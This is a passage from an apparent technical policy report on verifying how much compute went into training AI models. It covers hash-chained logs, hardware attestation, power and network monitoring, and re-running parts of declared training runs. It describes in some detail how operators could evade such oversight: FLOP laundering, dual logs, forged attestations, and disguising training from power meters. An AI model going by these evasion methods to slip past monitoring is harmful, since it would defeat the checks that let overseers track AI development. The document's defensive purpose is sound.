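Adding up all of a customer's jobs gives only an upper limit on the compute that went into one model. To work out the actual amount, the auditor has to know which weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) each job started from.

Suppose a developer trains model A with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. It then trains two more models from A, adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP to make model B and 3 × 10^24 to make model C. B's cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^25 and C's is 1.1 × 10^25, so both are above the threshold although no single job was. If the developer merges B and C into one model, the total is 1.5 × 10^25. Adding the totals for B and C would give 2.3 × 10^25, which counts A's compute twice. The record therefore has to list each source of compute separately.

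*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how hardware could keep such a record. Each accelerator would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small processor that monitors its data. The processor would count the accelerator's FLOP from when it is switched on. When the accelerator sends data to another, the processor would attach a log of every accelerator that could have contributed to that data, with a FLOP count for each. The receiving processor would add new sources to its own log and, for sources it already has, keep the higher count. A finished model would come with a signed certificate of the complete log. For a million accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

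The count is again an upper limit, since it includes anything an accelerator did before sending its data, related or not. But Petrie and Aarne note that it may leave out work whose results the accelerator never sent, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data. This could make the count too low, because the European Commission wants developers to include discarded samples of non-public synthetic data.

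A developer could also try to reset the count by taking a partly trained model out of the system and bringing it back as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They suggest admitting outside data only after an auditor confirms its origin or a waiting period passes. They calculate that if the hardware stopped every job at 10^26 FLOP and held outside data for three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP through restarts would take at least 30 months.

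One suggestion is that a delay of a few seconds might be enough for parallel jobs. The delay would hamper training that exchanges updates every second, but it would hardly affect a run like INTELLECT-1, which exchanges them every 38 minutes.

The same certificates could fill in the fleet ledger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an operator combine the certificates of all its jobs to show that the jobs add up to the data center's full capacity and that none contributed to a forbidden run. The auditor would learn the conclusion without seeing the details of each job.

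But the hardware doesn't exist yet. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that chips with the feature built in would displace others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on the feature. Until then, the auditor mostly has to rely on the developer to say which weights a job started from. The provider's traffic records might show a model moving between accounts or providers, but a single 800-gigabyte transfer is easy to miss.

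## How records can be falsified and how that can be made visible

Every method described so far relies on the provider's records being true. The records can be wrong in four ways, and an auditor has to consider each separately, because a technique that exposes an edited entry doesn't reveal a job that nobody logged. The table shows how each could make Northlake's run of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP look smaller or disappear from the records.

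| Failure | Example | Who could cause it | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record changed later | 16,384 accelerators become 1,638 | The provider or one of its employees; a customer that runs its own scheduler | A hash commitment lodged with an outsider |
| A record deleted | All the entries for March disappear | The same parties | A hash commitment, plus a duty to keep records |
| A record never made | A job runs on machines with logging switched off | Whoever controls the machines: the provider, an employee, or a customer that rents bare machines | Certificates that the hardware issues for every job |
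| A false value at the start | A training job enters the log as inference, or a counter reports half the true computation | The customer (names and descriptions), the provider or an employee (readings), the chip vendor (the counter itself) | Signed measurements from trusted hardware, and evidence from outside the chip |

A customer's ability to falsify records depends on the service it rents. On a managed cluster, it can give a job a misleading name but normally can't access the provider's database. On bare machines, the customer keeps its own job history and could cause all four failures there, but not in the provider's record of the allocation.

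The chip vendor never handles the records, but some of the numbers in them come from its counters. In a dispute over Northlake's run, an auditor might reasonably treat Nvidia as a neutral party. But when Google trains a model on its own TPUs, the chip vendor, the provider and the developer are the same company.

### Fingerprints for four job records

The defense against changes and deletions starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one.

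Suppose a provider's log contains four invented job records:

| Record | Customer | Accelerators | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Northlake | 16,384 | 7.2 |
| R2 | A university | 8 | 3.0 |
| R3 | Northlake | 16,384 | 5.5 |
| R4 | A drug company | 256 | 12.0 |

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers one record and the fingerprint before it. Writing H for the hash function:

h1 = H(R1)

h2 = H(h1, R2)

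h3 = H(h2, R3)

h4 = H(h3, R4)

The last fingerprint, h4, depends on all four records. Suppose an auditor already holds h4 when an employee changes R3 to 1,638 accelerators. When the auditor asks for the four records and recomputes the chain, the altered R3 produces a different h3 and therefore a different h4, which doesn't match the auditor's copy. Deleting R3 would also cause a mismatch. The mismatch doesn't reveal the original number, so the auditor still needs a backup or an invoice to recover it.

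Chains are slow to check because the auditor has to work through every record up to the latest fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one entry's presence in a chain of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their alternative builds on the Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs:

a = H(R1), b = H(R2), c = H(R3), d = H(R4)

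e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

To prove that R3 is in the log, the provider gives the auditor R3 and the fingerprints d and e. The auditor computes c from R3, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares the result with the root already on file. Doubling the length of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. For the 4 million jobs in Meta's eleven months of Slurm records, 22 fingerprints would be enough. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a proof of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million entries.

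The auditor also has to know that today's log continues yesterday's. Suppose the provider lodged e on Monday, when the log held only R1 and R2, and the root on Tuesday. The provider now hands over f, and the auditor checks that H(e, f) equals the root. If it does, Monday's records are still there, unchanged. Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was a tree that makes this check efficient for a log of any length. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, reports that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses their design.

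### Why the fingerprint has to leave the building early

A matching fingerprint shows only that the records have not changed since someone computed the fingerprint. Suppose Northlake's run ends in June, the provider rewrites R3 in August, and a regulator opens an inquiry in September. If the provider hands over its first root in September, it can compute that root from the rewritten records, and the two will match. The regulator can detect the change only if an outsider received a root before the August rewrite.

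A provider can therefore alter a record unnoticed until it lodges the record's fingerprint. A provider that lodges a root every night can rewrite that day's entries but nothing older. The regulator would learn almost nothing from a 32-byte root, so it could require them from every large provider without first suspecting anyone. This requirement would cover undeclared runs as well as declared ones.

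Crosby and Wallach designed their system for an untrusted log keeper. The log keeper issues a new signed fingerprint, or commitment, for each entry, and the client who submitted the entry must immediately pass the commitment to outside auditors. Even if the client and the log keeper later conspire to change the entry, they can't take back the commitment. In a compute audit, this would protect against a customer and a provider who agree after a run to shrink its recorded size.

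A dishonest provider could also keep two logs, showing one to its customers and another to the auditor. Each log, checked alone, would pass. To catch this, auditors have to compare the commitments that different customers received, or the provider has to publish one commitment for everybody. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they stress that tampering will go undetected if nobody examines the log.

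The method takes little computing power. The prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on a single processor core, or about 150 million a day, far more than the number of jobs in even the Alibaba system behind the ATLAS dataset. Telemetry could exceed that rate, since one reading every 30 seconds from each of 100,000 chips comes to about 3,300 per second. But a provider can collect many readings in one file and hash the file.

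Deletion needs extra rules because a provider may have good reasons to clear out old entries. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the log keeper delete entries of an agreed kind and prove that it deleted nothing else. A regulator could, for example, let providers discard the details of small jobs after a year but require them to keep each customer's total, which the regulator would still need to detect structuring. When an administrator makes an honest correction, such as repairing a missing end time in Slurm, the log should keep the old entry and add a new one that records the correction.

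### Log protection in commercial clouds

Large cloud companies already sell versions of these methods. CloudTrail, Amazon Web Services' record of activity in a customer's account, can show who requested which machines. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service can create a hash of each log file and, every hour, a signed digest file that lists the hashes. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links them in a chain. The customer can then check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since delivery, or confirm that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given period.

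This protects well against a customer's own staff, but it isn't enough for a compute audit. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says that the feature is on by default for new trails created in the console, but the customer controls the setting. AWS holds the private signing key, so it could in principle rewrite a log and sign a new series of digests, though an auditor who had collected the original digests each day would notice. The digests also cover only what CloudTrail delivered, not the separate log kept by the scheduler inside a rented cluster.

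Microsoft offers a more general tool, Azure confidential ledger. Users can add entries but can't edit them. The ledger can hold fingerprints of records kept elsewhere, so a provider could store the root of its Slurm log there every night. After each entry, the user can obtain a receipt, which Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger write transaction receipts* describes as a Merkle proof that the entry is in the ledger.

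At least three copies of the ledger run in secure enclaves, areas of an Intel processor that are meant to be closed even to the machine's operator. Microsoft says that nobody, including Microsoft, is "above" the ledger. But a customer's administrator can permanently delete an entire ledger, so a regulator should keep the receipts itself, especially when Microsoft is the provider under audit.

### Jobs that nobody logged and values that were never true

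None of this helps if R3 never entered the log. A tree built from R1, R2 and R4 is valid, and every proof drawn from it will succeed. The proofs will also succeed if R3 is present but describes Northlake's training as inference. Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious client "could insert garbage", and their system guarantees only that entries stay unchanged once logged.

Two systems published in 2026 try to close part of this gap. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses billing for language models used through a broker, which chooses the company that runs the model. The broker might bill the same call twice and leave out another. In the paper's system, TokenProv, both parties sign a record whenever a call passes from one to the other, and each keeps a copy. The auditor then matches the calls that the model's operator accepted with the receipts on the bill, one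 to one. If the broker omits a call, the other party can submit its own copy directly to the auditor.

Du and colleagues built a prototype and tested it with five models. Its throughput was 94% to 107% of an unmodified service's, and the auditing software rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, even though each carried valid signatures. Their proof that the audit is sound applies only to evidence that reaches the auditor. The system counts inference tokens and has not been tried on training.

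The idea could still apply to accelerator-hours. If the provider and customer both signed the start and end of every allocation, neither could omit an allocation from its records without the other having proof of it. But the method depends on the two parties having opposed interests. If both want to keep a training run secret, neither will submit its signed copy.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) addresses false values by linking each reported hardware measurement by hash to the raw observations behind it, and by testing whether the chip's calculations were correct. Suppose a chip reports that the product of matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which should agree apart from rounding. In exact arithmetic, each test has at most a 50% chance of missing a wrong C, so eight tests have at most a 1 in 256 chance of all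 missing it. For n-by-n matrices, a test takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for repeating the whole multiplication.

The method was tested on a few cards from Nvidia's two recent chip generations, Blackwell and Hopper, and 240 observations were archived. The researchers also tried to defeat their own method. They found that a cheater who knew the random vector in advance could get a result accepted even when its error was half the size of the correct answer. Deriving the vector from the reported result prevented this.

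For a compute audit, the test could help confirm that a chip performed a declared multiplication, but it can't show that the chip did nothing else that day. Alpay and Başaran also conclude that their records need backing from trusted hardware when someone has privileged control of the machine.

The same limit applies to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Software alone can't stop the machines' operator from switching off or altering the counters, or from feeding invented readings into the monitoring channel, so the classifier is reliable against the operator only if the hardware prevents both.

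### From attestation to a signed count

The hardware's main tool for this is attestation, a signed statement about what software it is running. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, built-in circuits compute the fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls it. With secure boot, the chip refuses to run firmware that lacks an approved signature.
2. The auditor sends the chip a random number.
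3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that the operator can't read.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against a reference value for approved firmware.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an answer recorded earlier, when the chip was still running approved firmware.

Attestation alone doesn't show how much computation a chip has done. The approved firmware also has to read the chip's operation counter and sign the total, along with the chip's identity and the time. A cumulative total is best because it is hard to omit part of it. If an H100's total rises by 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP between noon on Monday and noon on Tuesday, its average utilization was 40%, including any jobs the scheduler failed to record.

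The auditor needs an accurate time stamp to match the computation with jobs. An operator who falsified the clock could attribute an undeclared job's work to a declared one. Petrie and Aarne therefore require accurate timekeeping in their proposed monitoring hardware.

Accelerators don't yet provide such signed totals in a form that would withstand a dishonest operator. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and judged that on-chip metering still needs research and development. Adapting the performance counters already on chips would be quickest, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary. It could still be adequate for domestic regulation when the provider cooperates.

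One proposal that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 tiny security blocks over the chip, using less than 1% of an H100's area. Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that it could take up to eight years for chip companies to develop such features and for the features to become widespread, which is close to the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

Petrie and Aarne describe faster routes. A trusted program on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators could keep the record, or the manufacturer could change the accelerators' firmware. Both could work on existing machines but would depend on whatever security those machines already have.

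### What current accelerators can sign

Nvidia's recent chips support attestation mainly as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell systems with Intel processors, a remote party receives a measurement of the customer's virtual machine, signed by the Intel processor, and a separate attestation report from the GPU.

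The GPU's report identifies what the chip is running, but not how much it has computed. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists items such as the firmware and driver versions and whether the chip's measurements match the reference values. According to a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of firmware, but the attestation doesn't directly check the kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. NVML readings reach monitoring software through that driver, so the auditor also needs evidence from the main processor that nobody has modified the driver.

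NVIDIA says that its fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks the integrity of each GPU's firmware daily or on demand, using measurements that the GPU signs. The service also collects power, utilization and other telemetry, but through an agent, a small program on the operator's own machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows that the agent can publish its readings locally and that sending them to a remote service is optional. The agent's code is public, so an auditor can see what it is supposed to do, but an operator with full control of the machine could still run an altered version or none at all.

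Fleet Intelligence offers signed checks for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not for Hopper chips such as the H100. Even on supported chips, a daily check shows only which firmware was present when the check ran.

Connections between chips are another weak point, because large training runs depend on them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Nvidia's B300 systems, in which several customers can share the network that links the GPUs. A customer can verify that its GPUs are in confidential mode but can't yet get signed evidence showing what software manages the network or what routes that software has set up. An auditor relying on the same evidence couldn't confirm which GPUs were able to work together.

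### Certificates for every job

Baker and colleagues propose a stronger record called a workload certificate. When an operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the model and data will be. The chip's approved system software checks the declaration, or logs enough information for someone else to check it later, and signs a certificate linking the result to the code and data that produced it. A certificate would support the positive claim about a run, and a set covering every job would also support the negative claim for those chips.

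An operator could still hide an inconvenient certificate, so Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose a missing one:

- The chip could permanently store a count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 212 and the operator hands over 211, one is missing.
- The chip could keep the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents without power. The auditor would give the chip a password at startup, and the chip would return it later to prove that it had never restarted.
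- Each certificate could state how many accelerator-hours the job used. The certificates would then have to add up to the fleet's known capacity, as in the fleet ledger.
- The chip could slow down unless the auditor regularly confirmed receipt of its certificates. This would also give the auditor the power to disable a data center, which some operators and governments would not accept.

All of these fail if an operator can run the chip without the certifying software. Baker and colleagues therefore want any disabling of secure boot to be detectable. One option is a hardware counter of the clock cycles the chip spends running unapproved firmware. Another is to challenge chips at random times and require an answer before the operator could swap the approved firmware back in. They also consider clusters that mix approved chips with unmonitored ones, where each approved chip could require a certificate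 from the others before working with them.

A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software, and Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing records of how a model was trained. The complete system is still a proposal. Its hardest software problem is checking the declaration itself, because an operator may disguise a model's weights as ordinary data. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research challenge.

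### Reasons to doubt the hardware

A signed measurement is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust. Security researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware protections from large companies, sometimes with very small budgets. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing features and the hardware they rely on. Some products have improved, such as the iPhone, where publicly known methods of breaking secure boot were once common but now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

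Baker and colleagues also criticize how companies design AI chips. Leading AI chips don't have a separate area for security functions, which would be simpler to protect. Hardware companies rarely ask outside laboratories to attack their products before release, and strong protection can make a chip slower or delay its launch. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

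In an agreement between rival countries, an inspector may not trust the companies that design or make the chips. The designer could leave a hidden way around the security features, or misstate how many operations the chip performs per cycle, which would distort every compute estimate. Inspectors could compare the chip's speed with that of known devices, or take apart a random sample of chips and scan their circuits. Baker and colleagues think scanning could become much faster, but at considerable expense.

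Later evidence supports their caution. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys Intel processors use for attestation, with equipment costing less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier attack of this general type. With those keys, they could forge attestations from a machine that Intel's checks still classed as fully up to date. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without the protections of confidential computing, by presenting another computer's evidence as their own.

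Intel (2025) says its protections are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for the same reason. That position makes sense for their usual buyers, who trust the cloud company to guard the building, but in a compute audit that company may be the one under suspicion. Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence when the suspected falsifier is a customer, who can normally reach the machines only through software, than when it is the provider.

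Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing now accept only processors known to be in secure locations. An auditor could similarly register every processor in the data center on an approved list and check each attestation against it. One processor producing attestations for hundreds of machines would then probably stand out. Inspecting a few servers for physical tampering might miss the source of a forged attestation, because it can come from a different machine than the one it describes.

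Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip will be completely tamper-proof. Baker and colleagues suggest random inspections and tamper-evident security cameras. These measures require access to the building, but an auditor could start using them before the next generation of chips arrives.

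## Checking the records against independent evidence

Hash commitments and signed counters still depend on machines in the provider's building to produce a true record. An auditor can also collect evidence that never passes through the provider's software, such as measurements of the current in a power cable or a bank's record of a payment, and compare it with the log. Suppose the provider's log lists Northlake's 2,048 machines as answering users' questions for fourteen weeks, when they were training a model. No outside measurement would give that run's 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP precisely, but several could show that the log entry is wrong.

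### Sensors on a GPU's power cables

The current an accelerator draws changes with its workload. A Rogowski coil, a flexible loop clamped around the power cables, detects those changes without anyone cutting the cables. The auditor owns the coil and the recorder, and compares the current recorded in each period with the accelerator's log entry for that period. Gargiulo and Kulp see the auditor's ownership of the equipment as the main advantage over built-in counters, which the operator could falsify.

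Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reached 97% accuracy using 930 five-second recordings of one H200. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other kinds of work. The equipment took 10 million samples a second, but accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper recorder would probably be enough. Access is a bigger obstacle, because somebody has to install the coils inside the servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the auditor would need to monitor the site continuously.

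Their classifier learned from examples of training. Kimpson instead tested a signature check, which learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. The permitted work was generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a 168-million-parameter model. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating answers. When training ran in short episodes between periods of inference, the alarm typically started three seconds after the training did.

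An alarm from this check means only that the work doesn't match the declaration, and the work may not be training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, and a training run that discarded all its updates also triggered it. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors investigate before anyone concludes that a country has broken the rules.

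The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate when the chip is busy, because the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes. The results for those 28 minutes are consistent with up to six false alarms an hour. Even at one per 8.8 hours, sensors on 100,000 accelerators would raise more than 11,000 false alarms every hour. An auditor would have to monitor a small sample of chips or wait for windows to agree for much longer before acting.

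The signature check also depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, a failure the auditor would notice at once. But if the operator trains a model while the auditor is recording the reference, the check can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms on permitted work, so the auditor can't tell from the lack of alarms whether the operator is honest or the reference is corrupted.

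Kimpson recommends that the auditor witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions, since a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days. The auditor should also test the monitor with known training. One monitor that had failed silently flagged only 0.17% of the test windows, while the working one flagged all of them. The test has to resemble the work an evader would hide, because some blinded monitors still recognized plain training but missed training that shared the chip with inference.

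### A fast meter on the building's supply

A meter on the main supply cable could monitor a whole site's power use without anyone opening a server. If the log lists only inference but the meter shows the one-second power cycle of a large training run, the auditor has a contradiction to investigate.

Kimpson and colleagues track the rhythm as it drifts by cutting five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measuring the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looking for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually. In simulation, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

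The meter can be simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up energy over many minutes, couldn't show the rhythm at all.

All of these results come from simulated data centers. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real power traces. The size of the run relative to the site also matters. In the standard simulation, one training run accounted for 90% of the peak power of all the AI work. The method still detected every run when that share fell to 20%, the smallest they tested. Northlake's 16,384 chips would be 16% of a site with 100,000, and a 90-day run at the EU's threshold would occupy about 3%. An auditor would therefore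 want a meter on each hall or row of machines as well as one on the building.

Power readings are harder to interpret when training is deliberately irregular, when equipment smooths the building's power draw, or when innocent work has a rhythm similar to training. Smoothing equipment may be legitimate, because grid operators dislike large swings in demand. In that case, the auditor can put the meter between the equipment and the chips.

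In tests on a 30-million-parameter model, the most effective way to hide training from the meter required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for Northlake, its run would need 73 million accelerator-hours instead of 38 million.

### What total energy can and cannot rule out

The rhythm shows that training took place but not how much. Total energy is an imprecise measure of the amount. In the A100 study described earlier, Kimpson and colleagues couldn't use it to exclude hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. They also calculated how far that bound would fall if the auditor knew more.

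Re-running the declared work and measuring how much energy it needed would lower the bound to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knew the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. No method of observing that speed is ready to deploy, and without it the bound stays near 1 even after the re-run. If the auditor knew the clock speed and also made two assumptions, about what kind of work an evader would hide and what state the chips were in, the bound would fall to 0.059.

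Even a 5.9% error is too large at a large site. At their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is 4.5 × 10^25, more than four times the EU's threshold. This is only an illustration, because it applies a result from single A100s to a fleet of newer chips. Still, it suggests that total energy can help catch gross errors in a log but is of little use for confirming that a large site stayed below a limit.

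### Fingerprints of all traffic in and out

Inference for outside users also leaves evidence on the network, because their questions have to enter the data center and the answers have to leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every network link between the data center and the outside world to hash all traffic that passes through. The auditor keeps the hashes, and the provider has to keep the traffic.

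Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The provider delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output. If Northlake's machines had really been training, the provider couldn't supply fourteen weeks of questions and answers that match the hashes.

If a share p of the records is false and the auditor challenges k of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

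1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 challenges, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records, regardless of total traffic.

A single large file, such as Northlake's 800-gigabyte model, is much harder to find. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second would move about 97 million gigabytes in 90 days, so a copy of the model would make up less than a thousandth of a percent of the traffic. If the records were all the same size, the auditor would need nearly 400,000 challenges for the same 96% chance. The search would be more efficient if the auditor chose records from periods when an unusual amount of data left the building.

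The design avoids any processor that both sides have to trust. Optical splitters copy the light signal, so the provider can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor. The device also rewrites unused parts of network messages and evens out the messages' timing, to keep anyone from using either to send hidden data.

The scheme is still a design, and no working device exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The site would also need physical monitoring, because the device can't detect a disk that someone carries out. The device detects hidden computation only when its results leave the cluster, so a secretly trained model could stay inside unnoticed until its answers or weights went out through the monitored links.

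### Timing challenges for idle chips

When a log lists an accelerator as idle, an auditor can test that by giving the accelerator work. In the method of Monfared and colleagues, the auditor sends a task that includes a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and times the reply. An idle accelerator should answer within a known time, and a busy one should take longer. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the average time with a limit.

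The researchers tried four kinds of task, each of which loads a different part of the chip:

- searching for a number whose hash meets a set condition, which occupies many cores at once
- a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last, so extra chips can't speed it up
- multiplying large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores that training also depends on
- hashing a large block of data, which takes longer if the data isn't in the chip's own fast memory

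In tests where the GPU was also doing realistic work, such as answering questions with a language model, the reply times shifted enough to show how busy the GPU was. Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not as proof.

An auditor can tell from a late reply to one of these tasks that the chip was busy, but not what it was doing. A prompt reply shows only that the chip was free at that moment. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the tasks run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. The tasks use electricity and take time away from customers, so an auditor couldn't run them constantly. They would be most useful as unannounced checks on the idle time recorded in the fleet ledger.

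### Re-running parts of a declared run

For a declared run, the auditor can repeat some of the training and check whether the results match. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes requiring the developer to keep a training transcript, made up of the settings, the training data in order, and periodic checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, the auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the later one. If they nearly match, that segment of the transcript is probably genuine. The auditor would do this on a cluster that both sides trust.

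A genuine transcript gives the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), which an auditor can use in the formula 6 × N × D to check the declared figure.

The chance of catching a false transcript follows the same formula as the network challenges. Suppose a share s of the segments is false. A random draw lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − s, and k draws all do so with a probability of at most (1 − s)^k. The auditor therefore catches the fabrication with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k:

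| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 10 segments | With 29 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 95% |
| 30% | 97% | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small neural networks by re-running ten segments of each submission. When a tenth of the run was fabricated, between 31% and 49% of submissions passed, while the formula predicts at most 35%. When half was fabricated, none passed. The formula holds only if the developer must commit to the whole transcript before learning which segments the auditor will choose.

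The number of segments an auditor must draw hardly depends on the length of the run, so checking a large run takes little compute relative to the original training. If Northlake saved a checkpoint every hour, re-running 29 segments would take about 475,000 accelerator-hours, a little over 1% of the original training.

This check is weak against a transcript with only one false segment. An auditor who draws k segments finds the false one with probability k/N, where N here is the total number of segments. For ten draws from Northlake's 2,352 hourly segments, that is 0.4%. This matters for compute audits because a developer could understate its training by leaving out a stretch of it, and the transcript could be genuine everywhere except at the gap.

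In such cases, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take few resources on every segment. One test checks whether the model's performance improves along the curve that scaling research predicts. Nguyen and colleagues add that the auditor should confirm that each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* addresses a related trick, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones. It would require every run to start from random weights that the auditor can regenerate from a short declared number.

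Checking the training statistics can't replace re-running the training. In the *SciCheck* experiments, fabricated runs that copied statistics from genuine training got past every statistical detector, and the detectors did little better than chance.

How well re-running would work on a frontier model is uncertain. The largest network in those experiments had about 500,000 parameters, 800,000 times fewer than Northlake's. Identical training steps on GPUs can also give slightly different results, so the auditor has to allow for some difference. For one type of network, this allowance was so large that a partly fabricated segment passed. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact replay is hard to arrange in training systems built for speed, and that cryptographic proofs of training still require too many resources for routine use on large models. Other researchers have constructed false transcripts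 that passed an early version of the check and took fewer resources to produce than honest training. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model generates the training data as it trains, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance.

Re-running segments tests only what the developer has declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* addresses undeclared runs by requiring each of the memory snapshots described earlier to match a transcript. It calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year at an operator with 100,000 H100s would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end.

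### Purchases, payments, electricity bills and staff

Ordinary business evidence has no measured detection rates like those in the sensor studies, but it already exists, and outsiders hold much of it.

Chip sales records can reveal hardware missing from an inventory. At $30,000 each, the 3,250 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the EU's threshold would cost about $98 million, and the seller would have a record of the sale. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by then, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

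Invoices can reveal that a rental was understated in the log. At an invented price of $2 per accelerator-hour, Northlake's reservation of 41.9 million hours would cost about $84 million. If someone had changed 16,384 accelerators to 1,638 in the provider's records, the payment would be about ten times what those records implied. The auditor can find the payment in Northlake's accounts and at its bank, as well as in the provider's books. This check doesn't work when a company trains on its own hardware, because it makes no rental payment.

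Electricity bills are most useful for detecting training that was logged as idle time. Suppose an eight-GPU machine and its cooling use 10 kilowatts during training and 3 when idle. Over fourteen weeks, Northlake's 2,048 machines would use about 48 million kilowatt-hours if they were training but only 14 million if they were idle. On a dedicated site, the bill would be more than three times what the false log implies. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, a 90-day run at the EU's threshold logged as idle time would raise the bill by only about 2%, and a warm summer might raise it as much. Training logged as inference would be hard to detect from the bill, because both use a lot of power. Auditors can also compare the bill with the energy figure in the developer's AI Act documentation.

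Staff can explain what the machines were doing, which an auditor can't learn from bills or payments. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. They note that both have strong precedents and can be used to test a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models. A frontier run would be hard to hide from everyone on site. If Northlake's training stopped 760 times in fourteen weeks, engineers would have had to deal with many of those failures. But employees may be afraid to speak or know only part of what happened, and few could give a reliable FLOP count, so their testimony is more useful for helping an auditor decide where to look.

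The table shows which false record each source would expose most clearly.

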